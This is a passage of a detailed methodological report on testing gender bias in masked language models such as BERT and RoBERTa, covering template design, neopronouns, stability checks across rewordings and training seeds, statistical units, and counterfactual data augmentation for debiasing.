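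Many templates also rule out "they", which would need "are" instead of "is" in "[MASK] is a nurse". Masking a possessive avoids the problem, as does using the past tense in "[MASK] worked as a nurse". The tester can then add up the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", or of their possessives, and report each pronoun's share of the total.

A score that compares only "he" and "she" also leaves out people who use "they" or newer pronouns such as "xe" or "ze", known as neopronouns, so it can't show whether a model handles their pronouns correctly. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) describes a test that can. The test sentence is about a person whose pronoun is "he", "she", "they" or "xe", so it has a correct answer, unlike a sentence about a job. The model misgenders the person if a different pronoun makes the sentence most probable.

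Neopronouns are hard to fit into a single blank because, as *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) points out, tokenizers often split them into fragments. That paper also cites an earlier benchmark on which models chose the right neopronoun less than 10% of the time. According to *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), none of 22 language models produced a neopronoun in sentences about occupations unless the prompt contained one. This is weak evidence of a fault, since neopronouns are rare in ordinary text. Ignoring a pronoun that someone has stated is a clearer failure, and models do this with "they" too. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for longer texts, left out neopronouns partly because models already misgendered people who use they/them so often.

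### BERT's word choices compared with people's

*What social attitudes about gender does BERT encode?* (Watson, Beekhuizen and Stevenson, 2023) used data from two earlier experiments in which American participants chose or rated words and answered questions about their views on gender. The researchers used the data to check whose language BERT's predictions resembled most.

In the first experiment, people completed sentences such as "Sally is a ... from Utah" with "firewoman", "fireman" or "firefighter". These words have different numbers of tokens, so the researchers turned the problem around with Bayes' rule:

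P(role noun | sentence) ∝ P(rest of the sentence | role noun) × P(role noun)

They estimated the first factor with the CrowS-Pairs formula and the second from the noun's frequency in text like BERT's training data. They measured fit as the average log probability BERT gave to the words people chose. The table shows this as a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| Participants' views on gender roles | Women's names | Men's names | All |
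|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 24% | 36% | 29% |
| Moderate | 26% | 47% | 35% |
| Conservative | 25% | 46% | 34% |

BERT fits the moderate group best, with the conservative group close behind. But giving the three words equal probability would score 33%, so the fit is poor for every group, and for women's names it is worse than guessing. The main reason is that BERT often scored "fireman" above "firefighter" and "firewoman" for someone called Sally, whereas people rarely chose "fireman" for her. This may be partly because the formula multiplies by word frequency, which favours common masculine nouns.

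In the second experiment, 160 people judged how natural "they" sounded in sentences such as "My friend said they would be coming late to dinner". Watson and colleagues also hid "they" in the sentences and measured the probability BERT gave it. BERT gave "they" the highest probability after plurals and phrases such as "every dentist", where participants also found it most natural. The probability was lower after "my friend" than after "the dentist", and lower still after "my sister". BERT's predictions therefore reflected a subtle effect of social closeness as well as one of gender.

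BERT's probabilities had correlations of 0.59 and 0.60 (ignoring the sign) with the ratings of people with low and medium acceptance of nonbinary identities, but only 0.43 with the ratings of people with high acceptance. The high-acceptance group had only 24 members, so its average ratings are noisier, which by itself lowers a correlation. Participants who readily accept singular "they" also rate many of the sentences alike, which leaves less variation for BERT's probabilities to correlate with.

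Both experiments support the same conclusion, but a language model has no views on gender. A simpler explanation is that the books and encyclopedia articles in BERT's training data follow older usage, which people with moderate or conservative views are more likely to share.

### The masculine as the default

English speakers once used "he" and "man" for people in general, and speakers of many languages still use masculine nouns this way. In French, "les étudiants" can mean male students or a mixed group. Linguists call this use the masculine generic.

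Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026), in *Crossing the Gender Binary*, looked for a masculine default in English fiction. They removed uses of "man" to mean humanity, then hid "man", "woman", "person" and their plurals in sentences from 700 general novels and 336 works of science fiction. They sorted RoBERTa's five most probable words for each blank by gender.

| Hidden word | Masculine predictions, general fiction | Feminine predictions, general fiction | Masculine predictions, science fiction | Feminine predictions, science fiction |
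|---|---|---|---|---|
| man, men | 41.7% | 8.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |
| woman, women | 16.8% | 34.3% | 17.2% | 34.4% |
| person, people | 14.9% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 5.1% |

Masculine words replaced "woman" about twice as often as feminine words replaced "man", and replacements for neutral words also leaned masculine. The percentages don't correct for word frequency, so they may partly reflect how common masculine words are. The study's design is still useful for other tests because it counts neutral words instead of classifying every prediction as masculine or feminine.

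*Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2026) studied French answers from six chat models, most of them from 2024. Masculine generics appeared in about 28% of the answers to general questions that contained none, and in about 79% when the question contained one. Among answers that mentioned people, roughly 69% to 76% used masculine generics, with no significant difference between the models and human writers.

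Readers don't treat the masculine form as neutral. In an experiment that Doyen and Todirascu describe, English speakers followed stereotypes, imagining beauticians as women and politicians as men. French and German speakers, who read masculine plurals, leaned towards men even for typically female roles. A masculine job name is therefore a poor neutral baseline for a fill-in-the-blank test.

### Design rules for a language that marks gender

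The safest approach is to describe the role with a verb. The sentences below adapt the report's four themes to German, with "Er" and "Sie" as the options, and to French, with "Il" and "Elle". Apart from the pronoun, no word in them changes with the subject's gender.

| Topic | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory job | [MASK] forscht in einem Labor. | [MASK] fait de la recherche dans un laboratoire. |
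| Doctorate | [MASK] hat in Chemie promoviert. | [MASK] a un doctorat en chimie. |
| Housework | [MASK] spült jeden Abend das Geschirr. | [MASK] fait la vaisselle tous les soirs. |
| Childcare | [MASK] kümmert sich jeden Tag um die Kinder. | [MASK] s'occupe des enfants tous les jours. |

Words next to the blank need the same check. Spanish "mi" (my) is the same before "padre" and "madre", so "Mi [MASK] trabaja en un laboratorio" is a fair test. German "mein" and French "mon" change with the noun's gender, so they would reveal whether the missing word means "father" or "mother".

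Native speakers should check for words with second meanings, especially pronouns. French "il" means "he", but it also means "it" in phrases such as "il pleut" (it is raining). When the role is hidden, this second use could inflate the prior probability of "il" and make every role look more female after correcting for that prior. Using a matched sentence avoids this problem.

If the test needs job names, the tester can hide the job and compare two jobs within each gender. For "Die Frau arbeitet als [MASK]" (The woman works as a ...) and the same sentence about a man, the score is:

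ln [P(Lehrerin | Frau) / P(Ingenieurin | Frau)] − ln [P(Lehrer | Mann) / P(Ingenieur | Mann)]

Each ratio compares two words of the same gender, so the effect of the ending largely cancels out. Suppose "Lehrerin" is eight times as probable as "Ingenieurin" (female engineer) for the woman, and "Lehrer" is twice as probable as "Ingenieur" for the man. The score is ln 8 − ln 2, or 1.39, which means the model favors teaching over engineering four times as strongly for the woman as for the man. All four occupation names must be single tokens. Where writers also use the unmarked name for women, as in Dutch, the tester should add the probabilities of both forms in the sentence about the woman.

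If a test shows the job name, it is worth running every item with both the masculine and feminine forms. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) built such test sets in four languages for programs that match similar job titles. They compared the rankings for masculine and feminine titles and found some gender bias in every model they tested.

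The list should also cover the same three groups of jobs as the German test, chosen using local statistics. If all three groups get nearly the same score, as they did in German, the tester should consider whether grammar is the cause before reporting a bias.

The options for the blank should include a neutral word if the language has one in common use. If it doesn't, the tester should describe the result as a choice between two genders and avoid calling a score of zero "gender-neutral".

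## Checking whether the result is stable

A masked language model gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same sentence, so running a test twice doesn't show whether it is reliable. The tester has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the verb in the template or the random numbers used in training, and see whether the result still holds. Sentences are very easy to change, so it makes sense to start with them and move on to other models only if the result holds. If it holds across models too, the tester still needs to check that the model is using the meaning of the sentence.

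### Reword the sentences

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded Kurita and colleagues' template "TARGET is ATTRIBUTE" by replacing "is" with "was", "tends to be", "is prone to being" or "can be described as". A small group of language-technology researchers reviewed the new versions. Seshadri and colleagues then filled the templates with positive and negative character traits and counted the traits that the smaller RoBERTa linked more with male words, after the prior correction.

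| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| TARGET is ATTRIBUTE | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| TARGET was ATTRIBUTE | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| TARGET can be described as ATTRIBUTE | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of the four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The often-quoted 162% increase is the rise from 21.1% to 55.3% in the last column. The rewordings also moved the result in opposite directions, an even larger problem that the average doesn't show. Most traits leaned male with "was", but almost none did with "can be described as".

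However, good and bad traits moved together each time, which suggests that the rewording mainly shifted the offset, the lean that all items share. Each template has its own hidden-role sentence, and "[MASK] can be described as [MASK]" may be a very different baseline from "[MASK] was [MASK]". The experiment is strong evidence against reporting the share of items that lean male. It doesn't show whether the order of the traits also changed. A tester can check this by correlating the trait scores from two templates.

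The order of occupations seems fairly stable. Bao measured the consistency of the four occupation templates with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when different versions of a test rank the items alike. Alpha was between 0.80 and 0.98 for each of the 12 models. However, the templates are similar, since all four say that somebody has a job.

Less similar sentences can produce very different results. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, compared sentences such as "my father is a cautious person" with versions that use the word "personality", such as "my father possesses a cautious personality". For words about empathy, the larger BERT had a prior-corrected score of 2.49 without "personality", meaning the ratio of male to female words rose twelvefold, and 0.07 with it, meaning the ratio hardly rose at all. The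 same gap appeared in all nine groups of traits. But three of the four "personality" templates also contain "his" or "her", which the researchers had to hide too, and this extra blank may be the cause.

Researchers still find this problem in newer models that answer in text. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) repeats two influential studies of gender bias, using prompts that do or don't draw attention to gender, and describes the measured biases as brittle. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, rewording mainly changed how often GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. When the researchers reversed the rating scale, refusals to rate the intelligence of people in different places rose from 10% to 61%. A masked language model can't refuse, so it produces a number even for rewordings it handles badly.

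### Rebuild the item set

The next check keeps the idea of the test but changes its sentences. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* for two gender tests that use adapted models instead of blanks. One is Winogender, a set of sentences by Rudinger and colleagues for testing how models match pronouns to people. In a typical sentence, an engineer informs a client that "he" would need to make future payments on time. Selvam and colleagues added a clause ("who just returned from the beach") or an adjective, or replaced a word with a synonym.

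In the original set, a program based on SpanBERT looked less biased than the small version of a question-answering model called UnifiedQA. It looked more biased than UnifiedQA when the clause followed the client or when an adjective preceded the occupation. Some of these changes are not neutral. For example, one of the adjectives is "cruel", and a model may associate cruelty with men whatever the person's job. The clause about the beach is a fairer test, and it also reversed the ranking.

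In the other test, BiasNLI, a model must decide whether "The doctor bought a bagel" implies "The man bought a bagel". The correct answer is "neutral", since the doctor may be a woman. Putting both sentences in the negative changed one older model's score from 41.64 to 13.40 and switched its rank with RoBERTa's. The direction of the change is unclear, because Selvam and colleagues call it a fall in bias but define the score as the share of neutral answers, so a lower score would mean more bias.

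In their simplest check, they drew 100 random samples, each with a tenth of the occupations, and scored the models on every sample. The scores of three models overlapped so much that their ranking depended on the sample. A tester with 60 occupations can easily do the same with random halves of the list.

For masked models, Shrestha and colleagues show how much the choice of items can matter. The larger RoBERTa linked positive traits with women, with a score of −1.00 for words about serenity. The researchers then added the opposite of each trait and reversed the sign of its score, so that a model that linked good traits with women and bad ones with men would still get a negative total. The score for serenity shrank to −0.08, and only one of the nine groups kept a clear lean. RoBERTa had apparently linked both good and bad traits with women, so the original list made a general lean toward women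 look like a positive stereotype.

Shortening the list of gender words from 94 pairs to seven common ones had a milder effect. The larger BERT's scores kept the same direction in all nine groups but shrank by more than half in six.

### Paraphrase the sentence pairs

Ready-made test sets need the same check. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Pseudo-log-likelihood Bias Measures for Masked Language Models*, took the first 100 items of CrowS-Pairs and wrote three to five paraphrases of each, 383 in total. They kept the words for the social group and reworded the stereotype, for example from "bad at saving money" to "bad at pinching pennies". An item passed if the model preferred the same side of the pair, stereotypical or not, in the original and the paraphrases.

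| Model | Agreement on gender items |
|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 71% |
| BERT, smaller | 67% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 43% |
| MPNet | 43% |
| ALBERT, largest | 38% |

Across all nine kinds of bias, agreement ranged from 57% for MPNet, a 2020 relative of BERT, to 75% for DistilBERT. The definition seems to require every paraphrase to agree with the original. If so, a model choosing at random would pass less than a tenth of the time, so even 38% reflects some consistency, though it is far too low to support a conclusion from a single pair.

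The preferences changed so easily because they were weak. In most pairs, the log-likelihoods of the two sentences differed by less than 0.25. In one item about a crime, ALBERT slightly preferred "black" to "white" as the description of the man when the verb was "attacked" or "assaulted", and "white" when it was "ambushed". (The paper gives nearly identical values for BERT and RoBERTa here, which is probably a copying error.) Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya suggest treating such small differences as ties and reporting the size of each difference. Both suggestions are sensible because the usual CrowS-Pairs percentage doesn't reflect the size of each preference.

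### Change the training seed

Training starts from random parameters and uses the text in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained five copies each of the smaller and larger BERT, changing only the seed between copies of the same size. For each size, the table shows the average percentage of pairs in which the copies preferred the stereotype and the standard deviation across the five copies.

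| Test | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 58.2 ± 2.5 | 61.1 ± 1.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 68.9 ± 8.0 | 72.2 ± 2.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs, all items | 57.1 ± 2.8 | 60.3 ± 1.7 |
| StereoSet, gender | 59.1 ± 0.7 | 62.4 ± 2.0 |
| StereoSet, all items | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 59.0 ± 0.7 |

If one model's score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points across seeds, the difference between two copies has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Two copies of the smaller BERT could therefore differ by as much as 7 points on the gender items of CrowS-Pairs because of the seed alone. Five copies are too few to estimate this spread precisely, but a gap of several points between two published models may also be due to the seed.

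The copies also disagreed on individual items, which the averages don't show. On many items, three of the five copies preferred one sentence and two preferred the other. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show this disagreement either, since the smaller copies all scored close to 91% after further training to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of the smaller BERT. They built pronoun-resolving programs on each copy and measured how closely the programs' gender bias for 60 occupations followed American employment figures. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the copies. Training the pronoun programs added some of this variation, but the researchers attribute a large part of it to the random seed used to train BERT. A test of only one copy could have found almost no link with employment or a strong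 one.

Few testers can afford to train BERT 25 times, but Sellam and colleagues published all 25 of their copies, so anyone can run a fill-in-the-blank test on them. Averaging the results over the copies gives a steadier estimate. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports the same benefit from averaging for newer models with three seeds each, although it studied cognitive biases and varied only the seed of a later training stage.

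### Change the model

In the occupation study, Bao measured agreement between models with the intraclass correlation, which was 0.28 for a single model and 0.82 for the average of all 12. On this scale, 0.60 is good and 0.75 is excellent.

The two numbers come from the same data, and the second follows from the first. If r is the agreement for one model, the agreement for an average of k models is:

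r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.28 and k = 12, the formula gives 3.36 / 4.08, or 0.82. This high figure means that another 12 models of the same kind would probably produce a similar average, not that the models agreed with one another. Four models would give 0.61 and eight would give 0.76, so the formula is also useful for planning how many models to test.

The low figure also needs careful interpretation. Bao compared the models' log probabilities for each completed sentence, so two models count as disagreeing if one gives both "he" and "she" lower probabilities than the other does, even though this need not change the log odds. A model can therefore agree poorly with others on probabilities and still rank occupations well, as RoBERTa did when its scores reached a correlation of 0.80 with employment. Calculating agreement on the bias scores themselves would be more useful.

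The formula also assumes that the models were drawn independently from a large pool. Eight of Bao's 12 models were trained on the same encyclopedia articles and books, and several are versions or compressed copies of one another. Testing four models from different families, trained on different text, is a better check than testing four versions of BERT.

### Check that the model uses the meaning

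A result can hold under every rewording and still come from a simple association between two words. On short statements like Ettinger's robin example, BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in 100% of cases, but in 0% when "not" was added.

BERT did much better on negative sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The smaller model preferred the true ending in seven of these eight sentences, and the larger model did in all eight. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that unnatural test sentences can make a model look less capable than it is.

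A tester can compare "[MASK] is a nurse" with "[MASK] is not a nurse". If the log odds hardly change, the score may reflect only the presence of the word "nurse". This comparison is imperfect because people might mostly deny being nurses in settings where most of the staff are women. A clearer test states the person's sex. After "My brother is a nurse", the blank in "[MASK] works at the local hospital" should be "He", and after "My sister is a nurse" it should be "She". If the model gets these wrong, its answer after "My neighbour is a nurse" isn't very informative.

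Zhang, Rayz and Pradhan (2023), in *Counteracts*, tried a large set of added sentences. They put nine kinds of sentence before statements such as "The [MASK] works as a nurse", using 58 jobs and seven models, five of them masked. A sentence about something else, "The dog is in a chair", did not change which gender the models preferred. This is reassuring, but other results are harder to reconcile with an understanding of the text:

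- "The person worked as a nurse" reversed the preference of the masked models, though it says nothing about the person's sex.
- "The woman worked as a doctor" reversed RoBERTa's preference, though it says nothing about nurses.
- "The nurse can be a male" failed to reverse ALBERT's preference, while counterexamples built like the test sentence did.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ALBERT and RoBERTa respond more to the form of the added sentence than to its meaning. They found no clear pattern for BERT. They also describe the reversal after "The person" as a benefit, but a model that swaps one preference for another isn't neutral. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they counted words among the top three, five or ten predictions and classified many of them as male or female by the share of each sex among the people the words describe, which can bring the stereotype into the measurement.

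### Which units are independent

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result as large as the one observed. That estimate depends on the number of independent observations, which is easy to overcount when sentences are made from templates. For example, adding ten more words for people to Bartl and colleagues' 60 jobs and five templates would create 3,000 more sentences but add no information about other jobs.

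The right units depend on the conclusion the tester wants to draw:

| Conclusion | What has to vary |
|---|---|
| This model gives "he" a higher probability in these sentences | Nothing, because the probabilities are fixed |
| This model links the jobs on this list with men, however the sentence is worded | Templates |
| This model links male-dominated jobs in general with men | Jobs and templates |
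| BERT's training method produces the link | Seeds, jobs and templates |
| Masked language models in general have the link | Model families, jobs and templates |

To test a claim about jobs, the tester can simply average the raw log odds over the templates, which gives one score per job. A comparison of 20 male-dominated jobs with 20 female-dominated jobs then has 40 observations, no matter how many sentences the tester wrote.

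When both the seeds and the occupations vary, the tester can resample both. Sellam and colleagues did this with a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. In each round, the computer draws 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It draws 60 occupations in the same way and recalculates the result. After 1,000 rounds, the spread of the results shows the uncertainty from both sources.

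They used it to compare two ways of reducing bias by swapping pronouns in the training text. One had a bias correlation of 0.256 and the other 0.192. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call clearly significant. With the same data, resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132, so the evidence for a difference was much weaker once the calculation included both sources of chance.

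Mixed models are the other common solution. They estimate the effect of gender while allowing for differences between templates or words. Shrestha and colleagues used one to reanalyse Bartl and colleagues' English test, with the same version of BERT and the same sentences:

| Jobs | Original score | Score in 2025 | Variation explained by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female-dominated | −1.18 | −0.83 | 24% |
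| Balanced | 0.40 | 0.41 | 13% |
| Male-dominated | 0.99 | 1.00 | 50% |

All three scores were statistically significant, including the male lean for balanced jobs, which the original study had not tested.

The new test probably still understates the uncertainty. It allows some templates and jobs to have higher scores than others for both sexes, but it assumes that the gap between the sexes is the same in every template. The researchers' own result for "personality" shows how wrong that assumption can be. A mixed model can let the gap vary too, which usually widens the interval. Bao's analysis has a similar weakness. It allows each of the 12 models its own general level but not its own gender gap. Its test of the link between men and careers therefore has 385 degrees of freedom (a measure of the independent information in the data), while calculating one effect per model would leave 11.

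Shrestha and colleagues also reanalysed CrowS-Pairs and, contrary to the original study, report no bias in RoBERTa for any of the nine categories. They classify a result as unbiased if it is not significant or if group membership explains less than 1% of the variation. The first rule is too generous, because a real effect can fail to reach significance when the set of items is small or very mixed.

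### A worked reporting table

Readers can judge a result's stability only if the tester reports the checks along with the score. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), a study of models that process images, offers a good format. The study removed one template at a time and recalculated the effect, then resampled the templates to get an interval.

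The table below applies this format to two topics from the small item set, with 12 pairs of phrases per topic and five wordings of each. All figures are invented. The scores are double contrasts between the test sentences and their matched sentences, so a negative score indicates an association with women.

| What to report | Childcare | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Looking after children or a dog | Having a doctorate or a diploma |
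| Average score | −0.80 | 0.25 |
| Templates: lowest and highest score | −1.05 and −0.52 | −0.30 and 0.70 |
| Templates: range of averages with one left out | −0.87 to −0.74 | 0.14 to 0.39 |
| Seeds: copies of BERT with the same direction | 25 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Model families with the same direction | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Control: waiting for a bus or a train | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Control: "He" for uncle, "She" for aunt | Passed | Passed |
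| 95% interval, resampling phrases, templates and seeds | −1.15 to −0.45 | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| Change in the ratio of "he" to "she" | × 0.45 (0.32 to 0.64) | × 1.28 (0.78 to 2.12) |
| Verdict | Stable link between childcare and women | Direction unclear |

The result for the doctorate is "direction unclear" rather than "no bias", because the interval includes both zero and a doubling of the ratio of "he" to "she". Adding phrases and templates would narrow the interval much more than adding gender words would.

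The tester should register the templates beforehand, as Bao suggests, and report the results for all of them, including the awkward ones. Someone who picked one of Seshadri and colleagues' templates after seeing the results could have reported that either 67% or 6% of positive traits leaned male, depending on the template.

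## Comparing models by size, training data and debiasing

Once a test gives stable results, a tester can run it on two models to see which has the stronger gender associations. The models may differ in size or training text, or one may be a debiased version of the other. Debiasing is any change to the training data or the model that is meant to weaken those associations.

### Making the comparison fair

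A comparison of two models should use the same gender words, role phrases and templates for both. If one vocabulary lacks a word, the tester should drop that word for both models. Hossain and colleagues tested BERT and DistilBERT with pronouns and first names but used only pronouns for RoBERTa and ALBERT, because they found many of the names missing from those models' vocabularies. The pronoun scores can be compared across all four models, but an average that includes names for BERT but not for RoBERTa would be misleading.

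Both models must also be reasonably good at predicting English, because a model that chooses at random can look unbiased. Real models show a milder version of this problem. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) found that models that did better on tests of grammar and general knowledge tended to have higher bias scores. The correlation was 0.75 across 16 standard models and 0.83 across nine "BabyLMs", which learn from only about 100 million words. A low bias score is therefore more convincing if the model also does well on a language test.

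One language test uses pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks" and counts how often the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. Another hides ordinary words in text that neither model has seen. The tester should hide only words that are single tokens in both vocabularies, or the two models will have different tasks.

*GRADIEND* (2025) reports a result that needs this check. Before debiasing, the larger BERT gave "nurse" a probability of 25.7% in "The woman worked as a [MASK]", and its top seven words covered about 60% of the probability. Afterwards, "nurse" still came first, but with only 5.0%, and the top seven covered about 20%. The model may link women less with nursing, or its predictions about jobs in general may simply be more spread out. Comparing the probability of "nurse" for a woman and for a man, before and after debiasing, would help separate the two.

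### Larger models

Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, ran the most direct study of model size. They put jobs into "[MASK] worked as a/an OCCUPATION" and calculated the prior-corrected score, reversing its sign for jobs held mostly by women in the United States, so that a positive score always meant a preference for the gender more common in that job. They tested two sizes of RoBERTa and three of T5, a model that fills gaps by generating the missing words.

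The average score rose with model size in both T5 and RoBERTa. The share of jobs with a positive score also rose with size in T5, but was the same for both sizes of RoBERTa. Two other templates gave similar results, with one exception for the largest T5. The paper presents these scores only as charts, so it is hard to judge how much they rose.

Tal and colleagues' second test used the pronoun-matching sentences of Winogender. They added DeBERTa, another masked language model, and further trained the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun. Larger models were more accurate and more often gave the same answer for both pronouns, which seems to contradict the first test's results.

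To explain the difference, Tal and colleagues examined the errors. They called an error gendered if changing the pronoun changed the answer, and stereotypical if the model failed only on the sentence that went against the stereotype, such as one about a female engineer.

| Model | Gendered share of all errors | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, base | 20% | 17% | 3% |
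| DeBERTa, large | 32% | 29% | 3% |
| DeBERTa, extra large | 41% | 41% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, base | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| RoBERTa, large | 22% | 21% | 1% |
| T5, base | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| T5, large | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 17% | 16% | 1% |

The table supports the claim that stereotypes account for a larger share of the errors in larger models, which is narrower than Tal and colleagues' conclusion that larger models behave in a more biased way. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors, 20 of them gendered, and a large one makes 30, 12 of them gendered. The gendered share doubles from 20% to 40%, even though the large model makes fewer gendered errors. The share helps us understand what the model has learned, but the number matters more to people who use it. Giving the same answer for both pronouns is also an imperfect sign of fairness, since a model that always answered "yes"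 would meet that test.

Other studies found no consistent effect of model size. The table shows Hossain and colleagues' scores for 60 jobs, converted into typical ratios of the more probable pronoun's probability to the less probable one's.

| Model | "he" and "she", smaller | "he" and "she", larger | "his" and "her", smaller | "his" and "her", larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
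| RoBERTa | 3.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ALBERT | 1.5 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The larger RoBERTa was closer to equal odds with "he" and "she" but further from them with "his" and "her". These ratios include any general lean towards one gender, which Tal and colleagues' correction was meant to remove, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But de Vassimon Manela and colleagues separated the general lean from job stereotypes and also found a lower stereotype score for the larger RoBERTa.

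Webster and colleagues tested four sizes of BERT, from 29 million to 334 million parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, their count of words that differ by gender was 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 with nouns such as "the poetess", but 3.2, 4.2, 3.7 and 3.4 with first names. When they combined these results with tests of adapted models, they found no systematic trend. Most of these studies used one published copy per size, so some of the differences may come from the training seed. Larger masked models often have stronger job associations, but a tester can't tell from size alone which of two models will score higher.

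### Training text and newer models

BERT and RoBERTa differ in their vocabularies and training procedures as well as their training text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the text. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ettin models, which are better suited to controlled comparisons. They come in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and each size has a masked version and a left-to-right version trained on the same text. The 1-billion-parameter models were trained on only a third as much text as the others, which weakens comparisons with that size.

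Ettin also provides the closest available evidence on ModernBERT, a masked model released in December 2024, because it was trained on public data with a very similar recipe. A search of preprints found no fill-in-the-blank gender test of ModernBERT itself, though one may exist.

Weller and colleagues hid the pronouns in Winogender sentences chosen to go against job stereotypes, half with male pronouns and half with female ones. Both the masked and left-to-right versions of Ettin predicted male pronouns more often than female ones, but the masked models predicted neutral pronouns more often. Larger models predicted more female pronouns, though the increase was steady only in the left-to-right models. Since both versions were trained on the same text, the training method must affect pronoun choice too. These totals measure overall pronoun preference and don't show whether the models associate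 women with particular jobs.

In the usual Winogender task, where the model has to identify who a pronoun refers to, most of the small Ettin models did little better than guessing. The masked model with 400 million parameters was right on 69.2% of the sentences that go against the stereotype and 70.3% of all sentences. The largest was right on 65.8% and 68.2%, respectively. The standard errors on the sentences against the stereotype are about 3 points, so these gaps could be due to chance, but the test could also miss a real effect of several points.

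Trhlik and colleagues changed only the training text. They trained a small masked model on the BabyLM collection, in which about 3.4% of the sentences are toxic or hateful, and then trained it again without those sentences. Bias fell clearly and language performance fell slightly. When they instead removed the same number of harmless sentences, performance fell by a similar amount but bias fell less. This is good evidence that the toxic sentences themselves contributed to the bias score. That score averages CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which also cover race, religion and other topics, so the effect on gender alone may differ.

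Comparisons between languages are harder to interpret. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) reports more bias in models trained on one language than in multilingual models, with a smaller difference for Maltese than for English. It suggests that varied text reduces bias. Multilingual models may also show less bias because they are weaker in each language, which could be checked by testing their ability in that language.

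### Training on gender-swapped text

The most common way to debias a masked model is to change the gender words in its training text. Lu and colleagues called the method counterfactual data augmentation in 2018. It has five steps:

1. Make a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "uncle" and "aunt".
2. Find the sentences in the training text that contain any of these words.
3. Replace each gender word with its partner, so that "The plumber packed his tools" becomes "The plumber packed her tools".
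4. Add the new sentences to the text and keep the originals.
5. Train the model on the combined text, either from the beginning or as an extra round of training.

Suppose "plumber" occurs with "he" in 90 sentences and with "she" in 10. Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped gives 100 sentences for each pronoun, so "plumber" no longer helps the model predict which one to use. Replacing the originals with the swapped copies would put "she" ahead by 90 to 10. Webster and colleagues saw this kind of overcorrection when they gave models extra training on the swapped sentences alone. In some cases, the models then linked gender and profession in the opposite direction.

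Mechanical swapping also produces some strange text. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, the US treasury secretary Timothy Geithner becomes Cynthia Geithner, and "this guy" becomes "this feminine". A few such sentences probably do little harm among billions of words, but they matter more in a small tuning set.

Bartl and colleagues used a variant that replaces words in the original sentences instead of adding new ones. They swapped gender words and first names in GAP, a collection of 4,454 Wikipedia passages balanced between men and women. They then trained the smaller BERT on the swapped text for three passes and repeated their test of 60 jobs. The last two columns show the male scores minus the female scores.

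| Jobs | Female words, before | Female words, after | Male words, before | Male words, after | Difference, before | Difference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female-dominated | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.68 | −0.14 | −1.18 | −0.50 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| Male-dominated | −0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The largest change was for female words in male-dominated jobs, which rose from −0.83 to 0.13. Naming one of these jobs made female words much less probable before tuning and slightly more probable afterwards. Male words in female-dominated jobs rose from −0.68 to −0.14. After tuning, the ratio of male-word to female-word probability was 1.8 times as high for male-dominated jobs as for female-dominated ones, down from about nine times. On the logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the original gap remained.

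The test sentences were not in the tuning text, which makes the result more convincing. But Bartl and colleagues did not tune a comparison model on the same passages without the swaps. GAP was already balanced between men and women, so the passages themselves may have caused some of the change. Bartl and colleagues also suggest that the swapped text may have contained slightly more female than male words and names, which could explain why the female scores moved more.

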